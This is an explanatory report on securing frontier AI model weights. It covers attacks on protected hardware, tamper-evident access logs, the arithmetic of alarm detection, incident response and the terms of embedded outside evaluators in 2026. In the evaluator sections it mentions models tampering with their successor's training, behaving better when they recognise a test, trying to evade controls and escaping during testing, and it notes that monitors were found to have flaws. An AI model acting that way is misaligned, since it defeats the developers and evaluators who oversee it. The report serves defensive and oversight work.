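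Protection slows training more because the chips exchange more data. On the same eight-chip server, training took 11 to 13% longer in the better configurations, which would add 11 to 13 days to a 100-day run if the slowdown were the same on a large cluster.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that modern models no longer fit in the memory of a single protected environment and that accelerators support such environments inconsistently. The tests on Blackwell weaken the memory argument for serving models of a few hundred billion parameters, but it still holds for large training runs. The paper proposes running the main job without protection and later recomputing random samples of it inside protected hardware. This lets a customer check that the work was done honestly, but whoever operates the main machines can still read the weights.

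A developer that connects several accelerators also has to trust the cloud company. On the B300 server, software under the company's control sets the routes between chips, and Yin and Wang point out that the attestation report covers neither that software nor the routes. Published accounts also disagree about the accelerator's own memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the data there as encrypted, while Yin and Wang say that the chip only blocks outside access to it. A developer that worries about physical tampering should ask the manufacturer exactly how this memory is protected.

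### Attacks on the protected hardware

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected Intel's older protection system, SGX, on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, according to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the third attack, also called TEE.fail, in October 2025. It works on the newer DDR5 memory and affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the current systems for protecting whole virtual machines.

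The TEE.fail attack requires attaching a small device to the server's memory and controlling the core of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as cheap and taking three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret keys from fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. Because Nvidia's system relies on the processor for attestation, the researchers could also run AI programs outside the protected environment while making them appear to be inside it.

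Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it did not plan to provide mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026, and notes that Intel discontinued an earlier design that resisted such attacks, partly because that design was slow.

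A stolen signing key is especially dangerous because it undermines the second step of the start-up. A thief could buy a server of the right type, extract its signing key at home, and use it to forge a report that an unprotected machine is running an approved program. A key service that accepts reports from any genuine chip would send that machine the weights key. To prevent this, the developer can record the identity of every chip in its own data centres and have the key service reject all others.

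The thief would then have to tamper with one of the recorded machines, which is harder in a guarded data centre. But the technicians who work there have the best opportunity to do this, and confidential computing was supposed to remove the need to trust them. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's security level 4 calls for protected environments with defences against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude the attacks described here from the scope of their chips' protections, so a developer cannot rely on those chips alone to meet that requirement. At a minimum, it also needs locked racks, cameras and two people present whenever somebody opens a server.

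Some attacks don't need physical access. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Intel's TDX that a malicious cloud operator, or someone who has hacked one, could carry out. The researchers notified Intel in November 2025, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the signing keys of an older generation of AMD server processors. Physical security doesn't stop either attack, so the developer also has to install security updates promptly and have the key service reject machines that lack them.

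### What encryption does not stop

Attestation proves that a server is running an approved program, but that program may still leak. A flaw in the code that reads prompts could let an attacker take control from inside the protected environment. An attacker who breaks into the system that builds the program can insert a backdoor before anyone approves its fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that attackers can start an old version with a known flaw if its fingerprint is still on the approved list. Developers should keep the program small, have outsiders review it, and remove old versions from the list as soon as they retire them.

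Encrypting the weights on the serving machines does not protect any readable copies left over from training on ordinary servers.

The people who control the keys can defeat the system without breaking any encryption. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can approve one that writes out the weights. A foreign intelligence service might recruit that person, or a government might order the company that runs the key service to cooperate. An evaluator that wants to run its own tests inside protected hardware also needs approval for its program, and a developer with sole control of the list can refuse, citing security. Requiring written reasons that an outside reviewer can check would make such refusals harder to abuse.

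Encryption does not prevent misuse through the normal interface either. Someone with a hijacked customer account can ask the model for help with a cyberattack, and the server will decrypt the weights and produce an answer as designed. A rival can also train an imitation on the model's answers.

Encryption can even make such misuse harder to notice. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum essay, argues that the same protected environment can keep weights safe and hide customers' prompts from the provider. The developer's analysts could then no longer read suspicious conversations in the ordinary logs. The developer would have to run its misuse monitor inside the protected environment and release only the alerts, with enough of each flagged conversation for an analyst to judge it. Customers would have their own reason to inspect the approved program, since it would control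 which of their words the developer sees.

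## Logging access and responding to what the logs show

Some people and programs need access to a developer's weights, however well the developer isolates and encrypts them. Access logs show the developer how that access is used, so a careful thief will try to alter or delete the logs, and other thieves will want to steal them.

### What an access record should hold

The NIST catalogue has an entry on this, *AU-3 Content of Audit Records*, which lists six things that a record has to establish: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people or programs involved. A developer that is guarding weights should also record who approved the access and how much data left. If an engineer has a permit to move the four-bit version of Mistral Large 4, a file of about 610 gigabytes, to a new storage system, her record might look like this:

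| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Who | The engineer's own account, confirmed by her security key |
| What | Read one checkpoint in full and copied it; the copy succeeded |
| When | 14:02 to 14:10, Coordinated Universal Time |
| From where | Her work laptop, through the storage gateway |
| Under whose approval | Permit number and the colleague who approved it |
| How much data left | 610 gigabytes, to the new storage system only |

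If the record includes the permit number, a program can compare what she did with what her colleague approved. Recording the data volume from two places, such as the storage system and the hardware at the edge of the weights zone, is worthwhile because an intruder would have to falsify both. The log should also include failed attempts, since an account that tries 40 locked files in a minute should be checked. If an AI agent did the copying, the record should include the agent's own account and the name of whoever started it.

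NIST's full catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, suggests comparing computer logs with door records. A login from a desk is suspicious if the account's owner never entered the building. But door records can mislead if someone else uses the owner's badge, as prosecutors alleged an intern did for Linwei Ding. The catalogue also includes a very cheap control that shows each user the date and time of their last login. An engineer back from two weeks' holiday would notice a login from the previous Tuesday.

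### What a thief could learn from the logs

Logs of the model's work reveal more than records of who opened which file. Customers paste contracts, medical histories and unpublished code into their prompts. Some paste passwords, and AI agents often handle access tokens for other systems, so a stolen log may let a thief into the customers' networks as well as the developer's. The developer's own researchers also use the model, and their prompts may describe a secret training method.

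Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among a developer's critical assets because a rival could train an imitation on them. A service that produces a terabyte of text a day generates about 250 billion tokens, at four bytes per token. A thief who copied one hour of logged outputs would have about 10 billion tokens of training material without opening a customer account or appearing in the billing records. The log may also contain full reasoning traces that customers see only in summary.

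Some technical details in logs also deserve protection. *Expanding External Access* notes that an evaluator could use log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, to work out parts of its architecture. A thief could do the same with a log that stores them. The paper also warns that information about safety classifiers, the filters that screen prompts and answers, could help people get around them. A log of every prompt the filter flagged gives an attacker many examples of what it catches, and the attacker can compare these with the other logged prompts to find what it misses.

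Logging software can itself let an attacker in. RAND cites Log4Shell, a flaw that existed for nearly a decade in Log4j, a widely used logging tool. An attacker could take over a vulnerable machine by getting it to log a specially written line of text. A developer therefore needs to keep its logging software up to date and know where that software sends data, particularly if an outside analytics supplier receives a copy.

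### Making changes to the log visible

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes and deletions. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing the data changes the hash, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the developer calculates each entry's hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

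hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and || means joining end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

In a toy version small enough to work by hand, each entry is the number of gigabytes somebody copied, H is the remainder after division by 97, and the chain starts from 50.

| Entry | Gigabytes copied | Joined number | Hash |
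|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5014 | 67 |
| 2 | 233 | 67233 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 31 |

Suppose the person who copied the 233 gigabytes changes that entry to 2. The joined number becomes 672, which leaves a remainder of 90. The log still lists 12, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the change. To hide it, the thief has to replace 12 with 90 and recalculate the third hash from 908, which gives 35 and makes the whole log consistent again.

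The latest hash is now 35 instead of 31, but this exposes the thief only if somebody else kept the 31. An administrator who controls both the log and the saved hash can change both. The developer should therefore send the latest hash and the number of entries every few minutes to someone the administrator does not control, such as an outside auditor. Since an executive may be able to give the administrator orders, the company's executives should not be able to dismiss whoever holds the hash. The saved hash also exposes deletions at the end of the log. Without it, a thief could remove the last two entries and leave a shorter log that still passes the check.

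The holder learns almost nothing from the hashes. A holder who received a hash after every entry could test guesses about what the entry said, but the developer can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry. A developer would have trouble justifying a refusal to share these hashes on security grounds, even if it has good reasons to keep the log private.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. An intruder who controls a machine can make it log false figures or nothing at all, and can alter any entries written since the machine last sent out a hash. NIST therefore recommends keeping logs on a physically separate system, preferably with a different operating system, so that one flaw does not expose both. It also suggests write-once storage, a small group of log administrators and two-person approval for deletions. At security level 4, RAND calls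 for hardware protection of the monitoring logs, because states can often defeat software-only protections.

### Finding ten bad events in a million

An accurate record of a theft is useful only if somebody notices it. Suppose the developer's systems log a million events a day, ten of which are malicious, and a monitoring program flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of innocent ones. These figures are invented for illustration and are favourable to the program.

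True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Analysts would receive about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones a day, so only about 1% would be real. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 21 eight-hour shifts a day. People who find nothing in 99 alarms tend to give the next one less attention than it needs.

Better detection would barely help, since catching every malicious event would add only one true alarm every ten days. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, but this is hard to do without missing more attacks. The developer can instead reduce the number of innocent events. If most staff lose the ability to open the weights, and the rest use a narrow interface, there may be only 20,000 events a day to examine closely. At the original error rates, these would produce about 20 false alarms a day.

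Canary files are decoys that nobody has a reason to open. A developer might fill a large file with random numbers, name it like a recent checkpoint, and store it beside the real ones. An intruder who doesn't know which files are real may well open it. In the table's last row, each malicious event has a 20% chance of touching a canary, and a legitimate user or program opens one by mistake every ten days.

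| Set-up | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million events | About 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| One million events, false-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | About 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 20,000 events after narrowing access | About 20 | 9.9 | 33% |
| Canary files alone | 0.1 | 2 | 95% |

If the ten malicious events were independent, the chance that at least one touched a canary would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. They probably would not be independent, because an insider who knows where the canaries are can avoid all of them. As few people as possible should therefore know their locations. Backup programs open every file, so they would set off the alarm each night. The developer can exempt them, but then an intruder who hijacks a backup program can read the canaries unnoticed.

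The third row assumes that the new limits block none of the ten malicious events. If they blocked five, the share of alarms that are true would fall to about 20%, although the developer would be safer. The share measures how well analysts spend their time, so a developer should not use it as a score for its security.

Grouping alarms by account can also help. If 1,000 false alarms a day were spread evenly at random across 5,000 accounts, some honest account would reach five alarms in one day only about once every three months. An intruder who caused all ten malicious events from one account would stand out. NIST recommends comparing records from different systems for similar reasons. Grouping works less well in practice because a few busy engineers cause many of the false alarms, and a patient thief can limit themselves to one suspicious act a day.

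The 99% figure would be hard for any developer to measure, since known thefts of frontier weights are so rare. At RAND's fourth level, the developer's own staff and programs try to steal the weights. The developer can count how many of these attempts the monitor catches, but a thief using a method nobody rehearsed may be harder to catch.

### What to keep and for how long

Investigators want old records because a thief may go unnoticed for months. Ding's uploads continued for about a year, so a company that deleted its records after 90 days would have lost those from the first nine months. But the longer a company stores prompts, the more of them a thief can steal.

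The developer can set a different retention period for each kind of record. If each access record takes up 500 bytes, a million a day add up to about 365 gigabytes over two years, which is cheap to store and contains no customer text. A service that produces a terabyte of text a day would accumulate 730 terabytes over the same period, much of it sensitive. A developer might keep access records for two years, ordinary prompts for 30 days, and conversations that set off an alert until someone closes the case.

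Automatic redaction removes names, passwords and other secrets before the developer stores the text, but it misses some. If customers submit 100,000 secrets a day and redaction removes 99% of them, 1,000 remain. Redaction can also remove details that an analyst needs. Alternatively, the developer can replace each customer's name with a random code and keep the table linking codes to names in a separate store, under different administrators. An analyst can then follow one customer's activity without knowing who the customer is, and request the name if the case becomes serious.

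The developer can delete old prompts without breaking a tamper-evident log by putting only each prompt's hash in the hash chain and storing the prompt elsewhere. If the prompt itself were in the chain, removing it would break the chain. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) uses hashes in a similar way, in a design where a funding agency runs a language model inside protected hardware to help score grant applications. The hardware signs a record that links the application's hash to the model, the scoring rules and the result. An auditor can then check, without seeing the model's weights, that nobody substituted another application or changed the score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that the record would not prove the score was fair.

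A short retention period, such as 30 days, protects customers' privacy but can also let a company destroy evidence that a model behaved dangerously in testing. The developer should fix its deletion schedule in advance, exempt records of dangerous model behaviour from early deletion, and suspend the schedule when an investigator or regulator asks.

Detailed access logs affect staff privacy because they show when each person works, what they read and whom they contact. Thiergart and colleagues match monitoring to access. Staff with the least access are checked periodically, while those with the most have their use of the protected systems monitored intensively. This approach is easier to justify than watching everyone equally closely. NIST says that investigators generally combine logs with other sources, such as harassment records, only when they suspect someone of involvement in an incident,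 and that organisations should take legal advice first.

The developer should tell staff what it records and forbid managers from searching the logs for unrelated purposes, such as finding out who spoke to a regulator. A search of one employee's activity should require an open case and approval from someone outside that person's chain of command. The search should also be logged.

### Responding to a suspected theft

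Guidance on AI-specific incidents is still being developed. In slides on AI incident response, NIST proposes separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by their misuse or malfunction, and lists model theft among the attacks. A theft of weights can fall into both categories if the thief then uses the model. The SL5 draft has no group of controls for incident response.

Suppose that at 02:40 on a Sunday, a storage administrator's account opens a canary checkpoint without a permit. At one gigabit a second, the account could send out 7.5 gigabytes a minute, so the smallest compressed version of Mistral Large 4, at 233 gigabytes, would be copied out by 03:11. The analyst on duty needs authority to cut outbound connections without waking an executive for approval. They should also suspend the account, cancel its temporary credentials, stop any programs it started, and ask the guards to hold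 portable drives at the door. Closing the customer gateway interrupts the service, so the developer should decide beforehand which alarms justify it. An opened canary in the weights zone probably does, but closing the gateway for each of 1,000 daily alarms would make the service unusable.

OpenAI cut off Abdulrahman Alfozan's access gradually, but when weights are at risk, the possible loss is too large to leave open a route for taking them out. The developer may be able to leave the account apparently working while hardware at the boundary blocks everything sent from it.

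The team then has to preserve the evidence. It should disconnect the affected machines but leave them switched on, because turning them off erases their memory, which may contain the intruder's tools. It should also suspend automatic deletion, copy the memory, disks and logs, and send a hash of each copy to the outside holder. NIST describes a chain of custody that records each person who handled the evidence, when they collected or transferred it, and why. Without one, a defence lawyer could argue that somebody changed the files.

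After closing the intruder's way in, the developer has to replace passwords, digital passes and encryption keys, using a machine that the intruder never touched. Otherwise the intruder may read the new ones. Replacing passwords alone may not be enough. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service, which RAND describes, the attackers used a cryptographic key to forge digital passes and enter the accounts of dozens of organisations, so changing every password would not have shut them out.

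Investigators compare the storage records with the traffic counts at the network boundary to work out what data left. If the account read 2.1 terabytes but only 40 gigabytes of outbound traffic are unexplained, the thief probably did not get the full file over the network. But 40 gigabytes could still contain a smaller model, the differences between a public model and a private variant, or several weeks of access records. Someone could also have physically removed a drive. *AI Model Theft*, an unofficial response template, recommends checking where the company keeps its weights and checkpoints and how they can be exported. It also separates direct downloads from attempts to copy a model by querying it systematically, which investigators would look for in customer query logs. If the intruder could have altered the records and no outsider kept their hashes, the developer should assume that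 everything the intruder could reach was taken.

The developer should warn affected people before it has finished investigating. Customers whose passwords were in stolen logs need to change them that day. The developer should also tell other developers, who may use the same vulnerable software or share an evaluator whose account the attacker hijacked, and police and government cyber agencies, which may recognise the attacker. Reporting laws may also set deadlines. An early notice should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects, because a claim that no weights were stolen is hard to withdraw.

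### Why nobody can revoke stolen weights

Once a thief has readable weights, the developer cannot disable them as it could a stolen password. The thief would have to present a password to a system that the developer controls, but can run the weights on other machines, which never need to contact the developer. If the thief has only an encrypted copy, the developer can still protect the key.

RAND judges that the barrier to misuse is low once someone has the weights, so the developer should prepare for misuse after a theft. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find as many as possible and tell the makers of the affected software before the thief exploits them. If the model could help with biological weapons, health authorities and companies that sell synthetic DNA need to know what it can do.

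The theft also puts the version that still serves customers at greater risk. A thief can study the stolen copy without setting off the developer's alarms and develop prompts that defeat the live model's safeguards. The developer may have to retrain those safeguards or strengthen the separate filters around the model. Releasing a better model will make the stolen one less valuable to a competitor, but a criminal can keep using the stolen one as long as it is good enough for the crime.

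## Setting terms for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need many of the same records that a thief would want, such as unreleased checkpoints, reasoning traces and monitoring alerts. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some or most of what its staff can see. Each evaluator is another insider who could leak secrets, so the developer sets terms for what they can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish, though these terms can also hide problems.

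### Why evaluators want more than the finished model

Auditors who see only a model's outputs can miss hidden behaviours, as Casper and colleagues argued in 2024. Hurel and colleagues add that auditors' assumptions shape which prompts they try.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, raises the further problem of timing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months, long enough for the model to tamper with its successor's training. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can learn that from the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

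The Hugging Face break-in supports the point about timing, because OpenAI's models got out while the company was still testing them, and a check before release would have come too late. An embedded evaluator would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any outsider and didn't prevent it, even though agents had already misused the same internal service in May and early July. An evaluator reading the May records might have asked why the service was still running, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to act.

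OpenAI says it has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. An early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but it does not show them how the company uses the model. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, each participating developer shared its most capable internal models with their raw reasoning traces, and also explained how it used and monitored AI internally. The developers approved what METR could disclose.

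Some questions require access to a great many logs. Suppose a model tries to evade its controls once in every 100,000 internal tasks. An evaluator who gets 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts has only a 9.5% chance of receiving even one attempt:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With 300,000 transcripts, the chance is 95%. Nobody can read that many, so the evaluator has to run search tools over them. Running these tools on the developer's machines is safer than copying the transcripts elsewhere.

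The best direct evidence for deep access comes from a pilot at OpenAI in summer 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher for three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. With access to code and documents, they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this. Without a comparison, it is unclear whether the researchers would have found as much with less access, or whether OpenAI's own testers would have found the same faults a month later.

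### What evaluators can lose or leak

An evaluator's laptop may hold transcripts from an unreleased model, notes on its weaknesses and a login to the developer's systems. Disk encryption protects the files from someone who steals the laptop while it is locked, but not from malicious software once the owner has logged in.

Sharing the weights themselves is riskier. In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA, then under development, to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta's internal defences could not protect copies it had already sent out. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protections.

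Developers also worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, either deliberately or by accident in conversation. None of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues collect involves an evaluator doing so, but they warn that companies disclose few incidents of any kind. Evaluators do have the opportunity, since METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess models at OpenAI. A single breach at an evaluator with several clients can also expose all of them.

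METR has documented its own safeguards for confidential information unusually well. In a February post, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers working on that evaluation can generate or read the model's answers, and they use a private copy of METR's testing code.

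Much of METR's policy concerns accidental leaks. It warns staff about meeting titles that appear on room-booking screens and about betting on prediction markets with inside knowledge. It also warns them against confirming that METR does not have access to something, because a listener can work out the truth by elimination. New staff practise with mock questioning.

METR requires strong login methods and preapproved devices for most services, and it has its security tested and audited at least once a year. Its monitoring system escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. That delay may be tolerable for transcripts, but a thief could copy a full set of weights in less time.

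An outside auditor examined METR's evaluation platform for the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*. A Type 1 report covers the design of an organisation's controls at one moment, while a more demanding Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over several months.

In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that had tested its safeguards soon after the February post. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a fault in the server's login page left it open to the internet. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, a digital pass for using a developer's models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model time. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much model time, and because the developer had supplied the credits free, so METR received no bill.

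METR's internal barriers limited the damage, because the key gave access only to public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. In May those barriers came closer to failing. Attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were probing METR's systems, and a bug in METR's public website could expose a database in which METR had accidentally included some data from non-public models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR believes nobody took the data. It has since separated its public website from its internal systems, hired a security lead and made its credentials expire sooner.

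METR deserves credit for publishing this, and developers should expect similar lapses at evaluators that publish nothing. Neither mistake could have exposed material that stayed on the developer's own machines.

### Using the Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix compares eight kinds of access, from sending prompts to reaching the computing infrastructure, against eight risks. They based it on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They rate each pairing high if the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, medium if it meaningfully helps, and low if its contribution is indirect or limited.

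The row for reading a model's internals looks like this:

| Risk | Rating | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Someone copies the weights |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Someone learns enough of the design to build a similar model |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | |
| Jailbreak | Medium | Someone uses the internals to find a way past the safeguards |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Someone uses knowledge of the architecture in an attack |
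| Accidental exposure | High | Someone leaves a weights file in badly configured storage |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Someone takes over a research account |
| Access persistence | Not applicable | |

Suppose an evaluator asks to read activations from one unreleased checkpoint. The two high ratings depend largely on access to the weights file, which the evaluator doesn't need. The developer can run the checkpoint on its own machines and let the evaluator study the activations there, with no means of exporting them. The remaining risks are mainly that an account is hijacked or that someone learns too much about the design. To reduce them, Hurel and colleagues suggest hardware security keys, access limited to the agreed task, and review of the evaluator's queries. They make the developer responsible for technical controls, and both sides jointly responsible for most procedures and contract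 terms.

The last cell in the row looks like a mistake. Access persistence means a login still works after the agreed period, and a forgotten login that gives access to activations is a risk. A developer should set the evaluator's account to expire automatically on a set date, regardless of the matrix entry.

In this matrix, black-box access carries a high jailbreak risk, while read access to internals carries only a medium one. A developer that already lets an evaluator send unlimited prompts therefore can't cite the matrix to justify withholding activations on the grounds of jailbreak risk.

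The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They measure how much an attacker would gain from each kind of access, but not how likely an attack is. The matrix also has no column for what an evaluator would miss if the developer refused access. Because every kind of access in it carries some risk, a reluctant developer could use it to refuse them all. Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions, and a developer could follow their advice by recording what the evaluator would miss if each request were refused.

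### What the 2026 agreements allow

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had access to its systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has first-tier access to check what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report.

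Reports differ on whether METR is denied access to some material or only barred from publishing it. The same CNA article says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as grounds for redaction, as does UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can take material into account even if it can't publish it, but if METR can't see the material, nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether it matters.

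OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, on terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

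Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's work to contracting in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace.

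Apollo's terms have drawn the most attention. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that Apollo works on OpenAI's devices and that formal conversations must be on record.

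| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Six staff, announced in October | Six staff, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December |
| Devices | OpenAI's, which never left the premises | Anthropic's | OpenAI's | OpenAI's, on site |
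| Premises | On site, accompanied | Office space at Anthropic | Inside OpenAI | Temporary workspace at OpenAI |
| Systems | Internal code and documents | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk assessors have | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with raw reasoning traces, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff authorised by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | A point of contact; the terms mention no interviews |
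| Publication | A broad summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Source | The Straits Times | CNA and UA.News | Mowshowitz, UA.News and Infobae | Transluce |

Most of the variation is in systems, staff contact and publication. The developers all supply the devices and the workspace.

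### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the November agreements fall well short of that. She objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but also thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge.

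OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Both developers want to control more than access. Shortly before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. According to CNA, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new training method might be both a commercial advantage and the reason a model learned to deceive. In such a case, the developer's security concern and the evaluator's need for the information can both be genuine.

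The argument became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could request more. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff. According to Infobae, neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

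Apollo is meant to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from one stage of one model's training bear mainly on the first. Access limited to those records could be enough to start with, because OpenAI divides the assessment into two phases and Apollo plans a separate report on the other three claims. If access is still that limited in the second phase, Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, as Nightingale's researchers say.

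### What each restriction stops and hides

Requiring evaluators to use developer-owned laptops that stay in the building is the easiest restriction to justify. It guards against theft, malicious software on evaluators' own machines and forgotten copies, and it limits what evaluators can see very little as long as they can use their own testing tools. Transluce secured permission to use some of its own. But a developer can usually monitor everything on its laptops, including an evaluator's notes and draft criticisms. Its security team may need those records to investigate a leak, but the managers under review don't need them.

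The escorts in the summer pilot served as observers. They could stop a visitor from wandering into other rooms, photographing screens or planting a recorder. However, an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager while an escort is listening, so the escort should wait outside during interviews. METR has asked developers to permit private staff interviews.

Approved-staff lists reduce the number of people who might reveal something unrelated to the evaluation. They can also keep evaluators away from the people who know about a problem. Suppose three of a developer's 500 technical staff know about a serious fault, and the developer approves 20 people at random. The chance that at least one of the three is on the list is:

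1 − (480/500 × 479/499 × 478/498) ≈ 12%

If any employee could approach the evaluators privately, and each of the three had a 50% chance of doing so, the evaluators would have about an 88% chance of hearing from at least one. Apollo's terms allow unapproved employees to make contact, but Apollo then has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If that reduced each person's chance of making contact to 10%, the chance of hearing from at least one would fall to 27%. The 50% and 10% figures are invented. A developer that wanted to hide the fault could also leave all three off the approved list.

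Anthropic's agreement with METR weakens the claim that security requires such lists, since Anthropic has similar secrets and encourages its staff to share information. But Anthropic may be taking a bigger risk, and it has given this access to only one organisation. OpenAI could list the people evaluators may not approach, such as those working on an unannounced product, and allow contact with everyone else. It would then have to give a reason for each exclusion.

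Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumour and misunderstanding, but an employee's account may be the only evidence of a decision that nobody wrote down. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers at least know that a gap exists.

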